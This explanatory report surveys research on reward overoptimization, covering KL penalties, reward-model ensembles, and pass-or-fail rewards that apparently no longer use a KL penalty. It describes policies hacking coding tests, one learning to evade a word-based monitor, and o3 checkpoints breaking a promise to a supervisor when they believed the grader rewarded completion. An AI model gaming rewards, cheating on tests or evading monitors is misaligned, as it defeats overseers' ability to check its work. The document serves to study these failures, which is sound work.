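A quantilizer that ranked entire courses of action would limit the switch. With q = 0.1, it could raise a one-in-a-million tendency to at most one in 100,000. But it could not do much better than the imitator does on its best tenth of attempts.

### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and another was trained with reinforcement learning to play a teacher. A sentiment model rated how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was that rating. Mixtral without this training was the reference policy, and each transcript ended at 256 tokens.

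The researchers first tried a constant β, but it was either too weak to matter once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the teacher never learned anything. They therefore built a limit into the teacher's network that kept its KL divergence over the whole episode to 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and the two could exchange many empty messages in a short transcript. The teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, after which more silence was the natural way for the conversation to continue. With 10 nats, it also tended toward silence but couldn't sustain it as reliably.

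GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's in 89 percent of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher's in 85 percent. When episodes were longer but the total KL budget was unchanged, empty messages were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that trainers should focus on the total KL divergence of an episode rather than the average per token.

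A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to select behavior that the imitating model would produce one time in 22,000, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers answer students with repeated silence even that often. If they are right, the trained teacher is further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. This is their judgment about how people talk, and no experiment used real teachers as the reference. The results do show that a policy can move an imitator into a simple pattern with a small KL divergence. They don't test the claim that reward-seeking is simple, because silence would be just as simple under any other reward.

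### Asking for help

Their proposed remedy, which builds on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose the set contains two hypotheses, one that gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another that gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

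If the set includes the correct hypothesis, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a KL budget that holds against the imitator also holds against the person. The imitator also gives probability zero to any action the person would never take, so no finite budget allows that action. The set can be made large enough to include the correct hypothesis with any desired probability below 1, but a larger set means more disagreement and more requests for help. Requests still become rarer over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

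Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested an approximation. They suggest that several models might stand in for the set of hypotheses. But they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan stops working once people want an AI system to do something they could not do themselves. Another doubted that imitation is the tighter constraint, since anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards can probably extrapolate from past behavior too. The reply was that rewards extend further, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led there. Cohen and colleagues partly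 accept the first objection, writing that any such penalty could limit superhuman performance.

A commenter also compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. In both cases an optimizer searches for a large effect within a small permitted distance. They suggested checking that a response looks normal in summary as well as token by token. A true model of the person should already do this, because it would give a strange conversation a low probability even if each token looked ordinary.

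How well a weak bonus works likewise depends on what the worker would do without it. Flat pay is best in the ten-hour example only because the salaried worker is willing to spend five hours on each task. If that worker habitually spent all ten hours on the measured task, output would be zero on a salary too, and cutting the bonus would change nothing. An employer can at least watch how someone works on a salary before deciding on a bonus. A trainer can sample the reference policy too, but the samples come from familiar situations, and Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns situations that have not happened yet.

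## Scoring with several reward models

Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. A trainer can be cautious about the score in a similar way, by training several reward models and combining their scores into one proxy reward. This method leaves the KL penalty and the reference policy unchanged and aims to reduce the reward error X itself.

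### Building an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models, each on all the comparisons because models trained on fewer are less accurate. The models differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score and the order in which the model sees the data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) instead used three models, each trained on a different random resample of the data. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave a single reward model three output layers to save computation.

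The simplest way to combine the scores is to take their mean. The median ignores a few extreme scores, and the minimum uses only the least favourable one. A trainer can also subtract from the mean a measure of disagreement, either the standard deviation of the scores or λ times their variance.

These rules can treat the same response very differently. In the three-answer example, the exploit has a true utility of −5, but the reward model scores it 4. Suppose five reward models all score the plain answer 0 and the improved answer 1. Some overrate the exploit at 4, and the others score it correctly at −5. The table gives the exploit's combined score, with λ = 0.5 in the last column.

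| Models that overrate the exploit | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − standard deviation | Mean − λ × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −3.2 | −5 | −5 | −6.8 | −9.7 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.4 | 4 | −5 | −4.0 | −9.3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2.2 | 4 | −5 | −1.4 | −4.3 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The median fails once three of the five models are wrong. The minimum and the two rules that subtract disagreement still rank the exploit last when only one model is right, but no rule helps when all five are wrong.

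The minimum and the median also need the models' scores to share a zero point, which training on comparisons does not provide. One model might score two answers 0 and 1 while another scores them 10 and 11. The minimum would then always come from the first model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by adding a small term in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, because adding a constant to every answer's score leaves the best policy unchanged.

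### Averaging improves the measure

A reward model makes the same error each time it scores a given response, so a policy can learn to seek that error out. But some of the error depends on the seed, and averaging over seeds reduces that part. If each of J models has an error variance of σ² and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ²·[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J],

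as Afrin and Shihab (2026) set out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. With five models and independent errors, the variance falls to 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 0.6σ², and no number of further models can bring it below 0.5σ². In one of their tests, four real reward models reduced the variance only as much as 1.5 independent ones would have.

A more accurate measure justifies a stronger incentive. In the pay model, the best bonus rate rises from 0.25 to 0.63 if the employer replaces one measure with the average of five independent ones, but only to 0.36 if the five measures have a correlation of 0.5. Afrin and Shihab prove a comparable result for best-of-n. If the averaged error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected answer's score exceeds its true utility by at most √(2v·ln n) on average, apart from any constant offset.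 Halving v therefore lets a trainer square n without raising this limit. When n is large, squaring it roughly doubles the KL divergence.

The three-answer example behaves similarly. If four of the five models overrate the exploit, its mean score is 2.2. At β = 0.5, the tilted policy then produces the exploit 5 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent when its score is 4, and expected true utility is 0.19 instead of −3.07. But at β = 0.25 the policy produces the exploit 51 percent of the time, so averaging has delayed the decline without removing its cause.

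### Subtracting disagreement

Subtracting the disagreement between reward models lowers the scores of responses they disagree on and leaves the others unchanged. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how much to subtract. They treat the reward r of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution that an ensemble can estimate. They then look for a single effective reward to use in place of r, but two lines of reasoning give opposite answers.

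One extends the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, in which exp(r/β) is the probability that a response counts as optimal. Averaging that probability over the possible values of r and converting it back into a reward gives

optimistic reward = β·ln E[exp(r/β)].

The other imagines an adversary who may replace the distribution of r with a less favourable one, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The worst the adversary can do is

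pessimistic reward = −β·ln E[exp(−r/β)].

If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², these become μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β).

When β = 1 and three of the five models overrate the exploit, the exploit has a mean score of 0.4, an optimistic reward of 3.5 and a pessimistic reward of −4.1. A trainer who applied the Bayesian reading consistently would therefore push the policy towards the responses on which the reward models disagree most.

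The pessimistic formula includes the common rules as special cases. It approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks. For normal distributions, it equals the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues recommend this variance form for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula. But they also point out that it can fall below every score in the ensemble. In the table, it gives −9.3 to a response that no model scored below −5. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few models. With five models, the standard error of the estimate is about 71 percent of the variance.

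The pessimistic reward is what economists call a certainty equivalent, the sure payment that a risk-averse person values as highly as an uncertain one. In the pay model, uncertainty lowers the value of income to the worker by ½rα²σ², where r is the worker's risk aversion and α is the bonus rate. If α = 1 and r = 1/β, this reduction is σ²/(2β), the same amount that the formula for normally distributed rewards subtracts.

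The similarity extends to the strength of the incentive. Suppose a feature x of the responses has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The reward is wx, and the reward models disagree about the weight w, which is normally distributed with mean a and variance s². The variance of the reward is then s²x², so doubt grows as responses become more unusual. With the pessimistic reward, the tilted policy has an average x of

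(a/β) · 1/(1 + s²/β²).

Without the subtraction, it would be a/β. The second factor has the same form as the best bonus rate in the pay model, 1/(1 + rcσ²). If s² = 3 and β = 1, the policy moves a quarter as far as it otherwise would.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer reduces the rate on everything that a noisy measure counts. A pessimistic reward can be more selective, because the policy would still pursue another, independent feature at full strength if the reward models agreed about its weight. The employer weakens the bonus to spare the worker risk, whereas the designers subtract the variance because a policy that searches for high scores will find the responses that some reward models overrate.

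The formula above uses the same β for the KL penalty and for pessimism, so lowering β weakens the penalty but also makes the reward more pessimistic. As a result, the average x is largest at β = s and shrinks as β falls below that. Hahami and colleagues note that the two coefficients need not be equal.

### Ensembles on synthetic preferences

Coste and colleagues tested three of these rules with the method of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons, the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Since people often disagree about which answer is better, some experiments used data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong.

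The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Ensembles of the 44-million-parameter proxies improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. The minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy.

With PPO and no KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a penalty of β = 0.01 stopped it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of β = 0.2, and the final gold score was then much lower. An ensemble can therefore replace much of the KL penalty without also holding the policy back from changes that all the reward models score highly.

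Disagreement between the reward models grew during training. With noisy labels, it rose to about two and a half times its starting level when the policy maximized the mean, but it rose only about 20 percent under the variance rule with λ = 0.1. This supports the explanation that a policy trained on the mean moves towards responses that only some of the models overrate.

The choice of λ mattered little within the range they tried. This is convenient for trainers but fits the theory poorly. At β = 0.01, the formula λ = 1/(2β) gives 50, 500 times the value used in that experiment. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may make up for ensembles whose disagreement does not match their real uncertainty.

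The wrong labels in these experiments were random. Random mistakes make a reward model less certain, but they don't bias it toward any particular kind of answer. But people's mistakes are often systematic. If raters tend to prefer long answers, every model in the ensemble will learn to score long answers higher.

### Ensembles on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used data from people. They trained T5 language models of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters from scratch, five times at each size with different seeds. For each task, they then fine-tuned every one of these models into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The policy's three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles. In the news task, the reward models judged whether each summary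 was consistent with its article.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The largest ones averaged 71.4 percent accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But the models often gave their highest scores to different answers. When two of the largest models scored the same 16 summaries, their top choice matched 57 percent of the time if they had the same pretraining and 40 percent of the time if they didn't.

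The disagreement grew as the policy optimized one of the models. Picking the best of 64 summaries raised the average score by 2.21 on the model used for picking, by 1.96 on models with the same pretraining, and by 1.68 on models with different pretraining. Reinforcement learning also made the models' rankings agree less, especially when the KL penalty was weak. A test on familiar answers would not have revealed these differences.

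They then built ensembles of five reward models, either from one pretrained model with different fine-tuning seeds or from five different pretraining seeds. The table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the reference policy, according to a larger T5 reward model. The scoring models had 3 billion parameters, and each answer was selected from 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies. With a single reward model, the selected answer won 85.3 percent of the time on summaries and 77.9 percent on replies.

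| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Replies, fine-tuning seeds | Replies, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |

Different pretraining seeds helped more than different fine-tuning seeds under every rule. The mean did best in all four columns, so the advantage Coste and colleagues found for pessimism did not appear there. Pessimism did have a slight advantage with smaller reward models on summaries. With the smallest reward model and different pretraining seeds, the mean minus the standard deviation won 73.1 percent of the time, compared with 72.1 percent for the mean.

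Reinforcement learning experiments showed how ensembles and KL penalties work together. The next table gives the larger model's average score for assistant replies after training on the mean score from the smallest reward models.

| β | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

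Under a strong KL penalty, the policy hardly moves and the choice of reward model makes little difference. An ensemble was a better measure than a single model, and it justified a weaker penalty, and so a stronger incentive, up to a point. With a single model, the score began to fall once the penalty coefficient β dropped below 0.1, while with an ensemble of models pretrained from different seeds it kept rising until β = 0.05 and then fell too.

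The larger T5 judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons. Ensembles also beat single models in PaLM 2's ratings, but those ratings showed more reward hacking in the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

### Errors that every model shares

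Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns that the policies had picked up in training. In the preference data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected assistant replies were lists. After training with an ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the posts. Summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

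Policies trained on single ensemble members developed the same habits, and combining the members did not prevent those habits. The researchers' explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Suppose each reward model is an independent draw from the same training procedure, and let r̄ be the average score over all the models the procedure could produce. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of models J grows, the expected true utility of a policy trained on their mean score converges to that of a policy trained on r̄, at a rate of 1/√J. If the models' errors average out, r̄ equals the true utility V, and the ensemble approaches the result of training on V. Otherwise, it approaches the result of training on a biased reward.

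The rate comes from two steps. First, the typical gap between the mean of J scores and r̄ shrinks like 1/√J, as with any average of independent draws. Second, the difference in expected true utility between policies trained on two rewards is at most a constant times the typical gap between those rewards. Going from five models to twenty therefore halves the bound on the difference. But the constant can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β if no score exceeds M in absolute value. For M = 4, that is about 3,000 at β = 1 and 18 million at β = 0.5, so the theorem is little help in choosing how many models to train.

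Reward models drawn independently can still make the same errors. If the comparisons lead nearly every training run to overrate lists, that error is part of r̄, so averaging more models does not remove it. For example, if four in five runs produce a model that overrates the exploit, the mean score approaches 2.2 as the trainer adds models.

The theorem covers only the mean. Using the minimum score instead would probably catch this exploit, since the chance that every model overrates it is 33 percent with five models and 1 percent with twenty. But adding models also makes the minimum more likely to underrate good answers. If each model has a 10 percent chance of badly underrating an unusual good answer, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent with five models and 88 percent with twenty.

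The theorem also assumes bounded rewards, and averaging helps little against heavy tails. Suppose five models have independent errors with P(X > x) = x⁻³. One extreme score is enough to raise the mean, so large errors in the mean are only about 25 times rarer than in a single model, and their probability still falls like x⁻³. The minimum is too high by more than x only if all five errors exceed x, which has probability x⁻¹⁵. This probability is far smaller, but the tail is still heavy, so Kwa and colleagues' result would in principle apply even to the minimum.

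### Later comparisons of the rules

More recent tests give little reason to prefer a pessimistic rule to the mean. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The mean chose a correct answer for 10.0 percent of the problems. Taking the minimum and penalizing disagreement each reached 10.8 percent, a difference well within the noise. Perfect selection would have reached 37 percent. The five-model mean was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than single models, and the scores of its chosen answers were less inflated. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems on a typical attempt, so the test could not have detected small differences between the rules.

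Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, compared ensembles with a faster substitute. Scoring with four reward models took four times as long as scoring with one. For the substitute, they trained a reward model with several parallel components and merged these into one ordinary model, which was as fast as a single reward model. A language model compared the resulting policies' answers and rated most pairs as ties. The policy trained with the merged model beat the one trained on the ensemble's minimum score by 28.3 percent to 11.5, but beat the one trained on the mean score by only 22.0 to 17.6. A version that used fewer components in training lost to the policy trained on the mean. Even with the merged model, the gold score fell somewhat after its peak.

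### A crowd of evaluators

Models from different developers should have less in common than copies of one model trained with different seeds. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried this on GSM8K in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. Their policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the policy's solution was correct. The evaluator was not given the right answer.

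When the policy acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. The researchers compare this to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with any statement in a questionnaire.

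They then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. This is stronger evidence of shared error than it may seem, because averaging log-probabilities gives a single very low probability a lot of weight. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and the fourth puts it at 0.001, the average corresponds to a probability of only 0.18. The policy must have found solutions that most of the evaluators scored highly.

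Such an error could not have been detected from the evaluators' scores alone, as Afrin and Shihab prove by substitution. If a response's true utility rises by any amount and every model's error falls by the same amount, all the scores stay the same. A response that five models correctly score at 4 therefore gets the same scores as one that all five overrate at 4, so disagreement between the models can reveal only errors they do not share. Detecting shared errors requires information from outside the ensemble or further assumptions about the errors.

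Rentschler and Roberts used the policy itself as the only evaluator and showed it the correct answer when it graded some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable through the long training run when the answer was available for 10 percent of the problems, and declined only slightly when it was available for 1 percent.

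## What happens when training drops the KL penalty

Rentschler and Roberts showed their evaluator the correct answers to only some of the problems, but many trainers now check every answer. They give the policy mathematics problems with known solutions, or programming tasks with tests, and a program returns 1 if the answer matches or the tests pass and 0 otherwise. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training loop is the same as in RLHF except that the check replaces the reward model, and many published methods also set β to zero.

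### Current practice

GRPO, which DeepSeek published in 2024, included a KL penalty. Two revisions from 2025, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, dropped it. The DAPO team reasoned that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The Dr. GRPO team argued that a rule-based check, unlike a reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run a reference model.

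Lambert shows the logs of a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with no KL penalty (β = 0). Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence from the reference policy rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert considers healthy. The developers of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and recent Kimi models are trained without a reference policy. Lambert and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they chose β = 0 for TMax, a method for training agents that work in a computer's terminal.

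Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the largest published runs, a four-week GRPO-style run on 10,500 processors that produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks. The report describes many measures for keeping that run stable, but no penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

Other recent methods keep the penalty. *AgentV-RL* (2026) subtracts a KL term while training models to judge whether solutions are correct, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), which trains research agents, uses a base KL coefficient β₀ and raises it for unlikely tokens in failed attempts. This is meant to keep training stable and stop the policy's outputs from losing variety too early, which has little to do with errors in the reward.

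Nearly all of this evidence comes from academic groups and developers that release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish the training objectives of their main models, so it is unclear how typical the open methods are.

### A KL penalty on a pass-or-fail reward

When the reward is either 0 or 1, the tilted policy multiplies the probability of every passing response by e^(1/β) and then rescales. If the reference policy passes with probability p, the trained policy's odds of passing are

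e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p).

The policy therefore passes more than half the time only if β is below 1/ln[(1 − p)/p], where p is the reference policy's pass rate. Harder tasks need a weaker penalty for the policy to learn them. The threshold is 0.145 for a task the reference policy passes once in a thousand attempts, and 0.072 for one it passes once in a million.

Long responses make the problem worse. If a new style of reasoning changes the policy by only 0.01 nats per token, the divergence over a 10,000-token response is 100 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty would be 5, while the maximum reward is 1.

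If the tests have a loophole, some responses can pass without solving the task. These hacks score 1, the same as honest solutions, so the tilt keeps the ratio of hacks to honest solutions the same as in the reference policy. If the reference policy solves a task honestly 30 percent of the time and hacks it 1 percent of the time, hacks make up about 3 percent of the passes at every β.

On a hard task, the same property works against the trainer. Suppose the reference policy finds the honest solution once in a million attempts and the hack once in a thousand. At β = 0.1, the trained policy hacks 96 percent of the time and solves the task honestly 0.1 percent of the time. Lowering β makes both more common, but at every β the hack is a thousand times as common as the honest solution, so no choice of β produces a policy that mostly solves the task honestly.

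### What still holds the policy back

Methods without a KL penalty usually keep PPO's clipping. Each update compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that produced the response. For a good response, once this ratio passes a limit, often about 1.2, raising the token's probability further no longer improves the training objective. The limit applies to each round of training, not the whole run, so changes can compound. Twenty rounds at a limit of 1.2 would raise a token's probability from 1 percent to 38 percent.

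Some newer methods ignore tokens whose probabilities have changed too much since the response was sampled. Lambert explains that long tasks with many tool calls have made this the more pressing kind of drift. The software that generates responses and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities, and the policy may change while a response is still being generated. In TMax, instability was absent when tasks took fewer than five turns and grew once they took more than ten.

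Reflection AI kept this gap small. The median KL divergence between the sampling policy and the policy in training was 0.00022 nats per token, although the sampled tokens were on average five policy versions old. But the sampling policy is a recent copy that is updated throughout training, so this divergence can stay tiny even when the run moves the policy far from where it started.

The policy also stops changing when the training run ends, but this is early stopping only in a loose sense. Beam's scores were still improving with more training and showed no sign of a plateau, so they gave no reason to stop.

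The policy also tends somewhat to stay near its starting point without any penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO at β = 0 with supervised training on example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can, then tested the models on unrelated skills. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept their earlier abilities almost unchanged as accuracy on the new task rose. Those given supervised training reached similar accuracy but lost earlier abilities, most steeply after training on mathematics.

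The amount a model forgot depended mainly on how far it had moved on the new task, measured by KL(π₀‖π). The penalty uses the reverse order, KL(π‖π₀). In a small image-classification task, a quadratic curve in KL(π₀‖π) explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93 percent for KL(π‖π₀). For the language models, KL(π₀‖π) explained 71 percent. Changes in the model's weights and internal activations predicted forgetting much less well.

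To find out why reinforcement learning moved the model less, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a version that learned only from the policy's correct answers. It behaved much like GRPO. A method that used wrong answers but took all its examples from sources other than the policy behaved like supervised training. The difference came from the policy learning from its own samples. They also built training labels for the image task that were as close as possible to the original model's behavior, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

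They also prove that, for a pass-or-fail reward and under certain conditions, training converges to the always-passing policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. If the policy can represent any distribution, this is the starting policy with its failures removed, and the divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the starting pass rate. For a policy that starts out passing 31 percent of the time, the divergence is only 1.17 nats.

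The closest policy in this sense is also the limit of the tilted policy as β goes to zero, so it has the same 3 percent of hacks in the easy example above. Ordinary gradient ascent would reach a slightly different policy, because it changes common responses first. Suppose we repeat the calculation with one adjustable number for each of three responses: an honest solution, a hack and a failure. By the time the policy passes 99 percent of the time, the hack's share of passes has fallen from 3 percent to 0.2 percent. Both policies are then about 1.1 nats from the starting policy. If the hack had been the more common way to pass, gradient ascent would have favored it just as strongly, and we could not have detected the difference from the divergence.

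*RL's Razor* is therefore good evidence that a policy trained without a KL penalty keeps its other skills, but weak evidence that it will pass tests without cheating. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know whether their results hold for the largest models, and they did not study training on outdated samples, which large runs such as Beam's rely on.

### Hacking on checkable tasks

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) varied the KL penalty in experiments small enough to compute the training gradients exactly. A policy that learned each prompt separately always hacked less than the base model, as the calculation above would suggest. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so if a hack works the same way on many tasks, training on any one of them can reinforce it. When prompts shared parameters, the results ranged, depending on the conditions, from 93 percent accuracy with hacks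 making up 5 percent of passing answers to zero accuracy with hacks making up all of them.

A KL penalty did harm where sharing was reducing the hacks. Raising β to 0.3 returned the policy to the base model's mix of honest and hacked passes, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. The paper concludes that "KL is not a free defense", since it helps only if the base model's mix is better than the one training would reach. That condition also fits Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiment, in which a KL penalty prevented a collapse in accuracy.

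Few experiments vary the KL coefficient β in realistic coding tasks. Most of the coding evidence is about detecting and punishing hacks. *hacktrace* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems and rewarded it for passing the visible tests. The prompt permitted shortcuts, and the researchers chose the setup because it produces cheating. With plain GRPO, 82 to 91 percent of passes were cheats, and only 5 to 8 percent of attempts passed honestly.

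Subtracting a multiple of a monitor's score from the reward reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's cheating from 95.9 percent of passes to 4.0 percent, and 37.6 percent of attempts passed honestly. The monitor for this model used the model's internal states. Weak penalties did not suppress the shortcuts, and the policy learned to evade a monitor based on word frequencies by changing its wording. These rates show what training can do when a loophole is easy to find and do not measure how often ordinary runs go wrong.

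*Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several remedies on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model whose supervised training had included hacked solutions. All of them brought hacking below 20 percent, but only two preserved the model's performance on the real task. One applied a fixed penalty whenever the trainer detected a hack. The other removed the hacked examples from the supervised data before reinforcement learning began, which kept hacking near zero throughout. This filtering changes the starting policy's mix of genuine and hacked passes, which a KL penalty preserves.

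The fixed penalty also reduced hacking on other programming problems, from 38 to 15 percent on the HumanEval benchmark and from 14 to 3 percent on LeetCode problems. Both remedies require someone to know which solutions are hacks, at least for a time. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that training with several remedies in a coding environment that had no loophole did not measurably reduce coding ability with any of them.

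Reflection AI dealt with hacking at a much larger scale. Its engineers ran submitted code in a separate environment, deleted later versions of the code that might reveal the solution, and had an adversarial agent try to pass terminal tasks without doing the work. They threw out every task the agent passed this way. During training, a second model inspected passing submissions to software and terminal tasks and set the correctness reward to zero if it found a hack. The policy kept finding new hacks, so the team had to update the second model's instructions during the run. The account of the training run doesn't include a rate of hacking.

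Setting the reward to zero for a detected hack treats it the same as a failure, so the policy still has an incentive to hack tasks it can't solve. Suppose the inspector catches 90 percent of hacks. Hacking then earns 0.1 on average, which is less than the 1 earned by an honest solution but more than the 0 earned by failing. If the trainer instead subtracted 10 from the reward for each detected hack, hacking would be worse than failing whenever the inspector caught more than one hack in ten.

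GRPO can strengthen this incentive on hard tasks. It usually takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for its group of attempts, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight attempts pass, each pass gets a value of 1. If only one passes, it gets 2.6. If that one pass is an undetected hack, it therefore influences the policy more than any one honest solution to a task the policy already solves half the time.

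### Learning what the grader wants

Hacking tests is different from what *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) calls reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn reward and acts accordingly. A policy can hack its tests without any idea of what a test is, as the boat that circled its targets did. A reward-seeking model might never hack its tests. If it could cheat but refrains only because a grader might notice, its good behavior may not last once it believes nobody is checking.

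Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a way to measure this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced the same choice, so any difference in what they chose had to come from their beliefs about the grader and OpenAI's leadership.

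Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
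|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. Later checkpoints also sided more with the grader in 14 coding evaluations where its preferences on matters such as quotation marks conflicted with those of users or developers, though the size of the increase varied between evaluations. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the model's preferences changed little during training. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

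Comparing stages of one run cannot show whether a KL penalty would have slowed the trend. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the trend on Olmo 3 and found no effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on checkable rewards. The two models differ in too many ways to tell from these results why only one showed the trend.

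Some drift of this kind is to be expected because, as a reward's influence grows, a habit of thought spreads or fades according to its covariance with the reward, just as true utility rises or falls. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20 percent of attempts and passes 60 percent of those, compared with 50 percent of the rest. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016, so the habit spreads even though no one rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) showed this with GRPO on a small artificial policy. A trait that was not part of the reward rose when it was positively correlated with success and fell when the correlation was negative.

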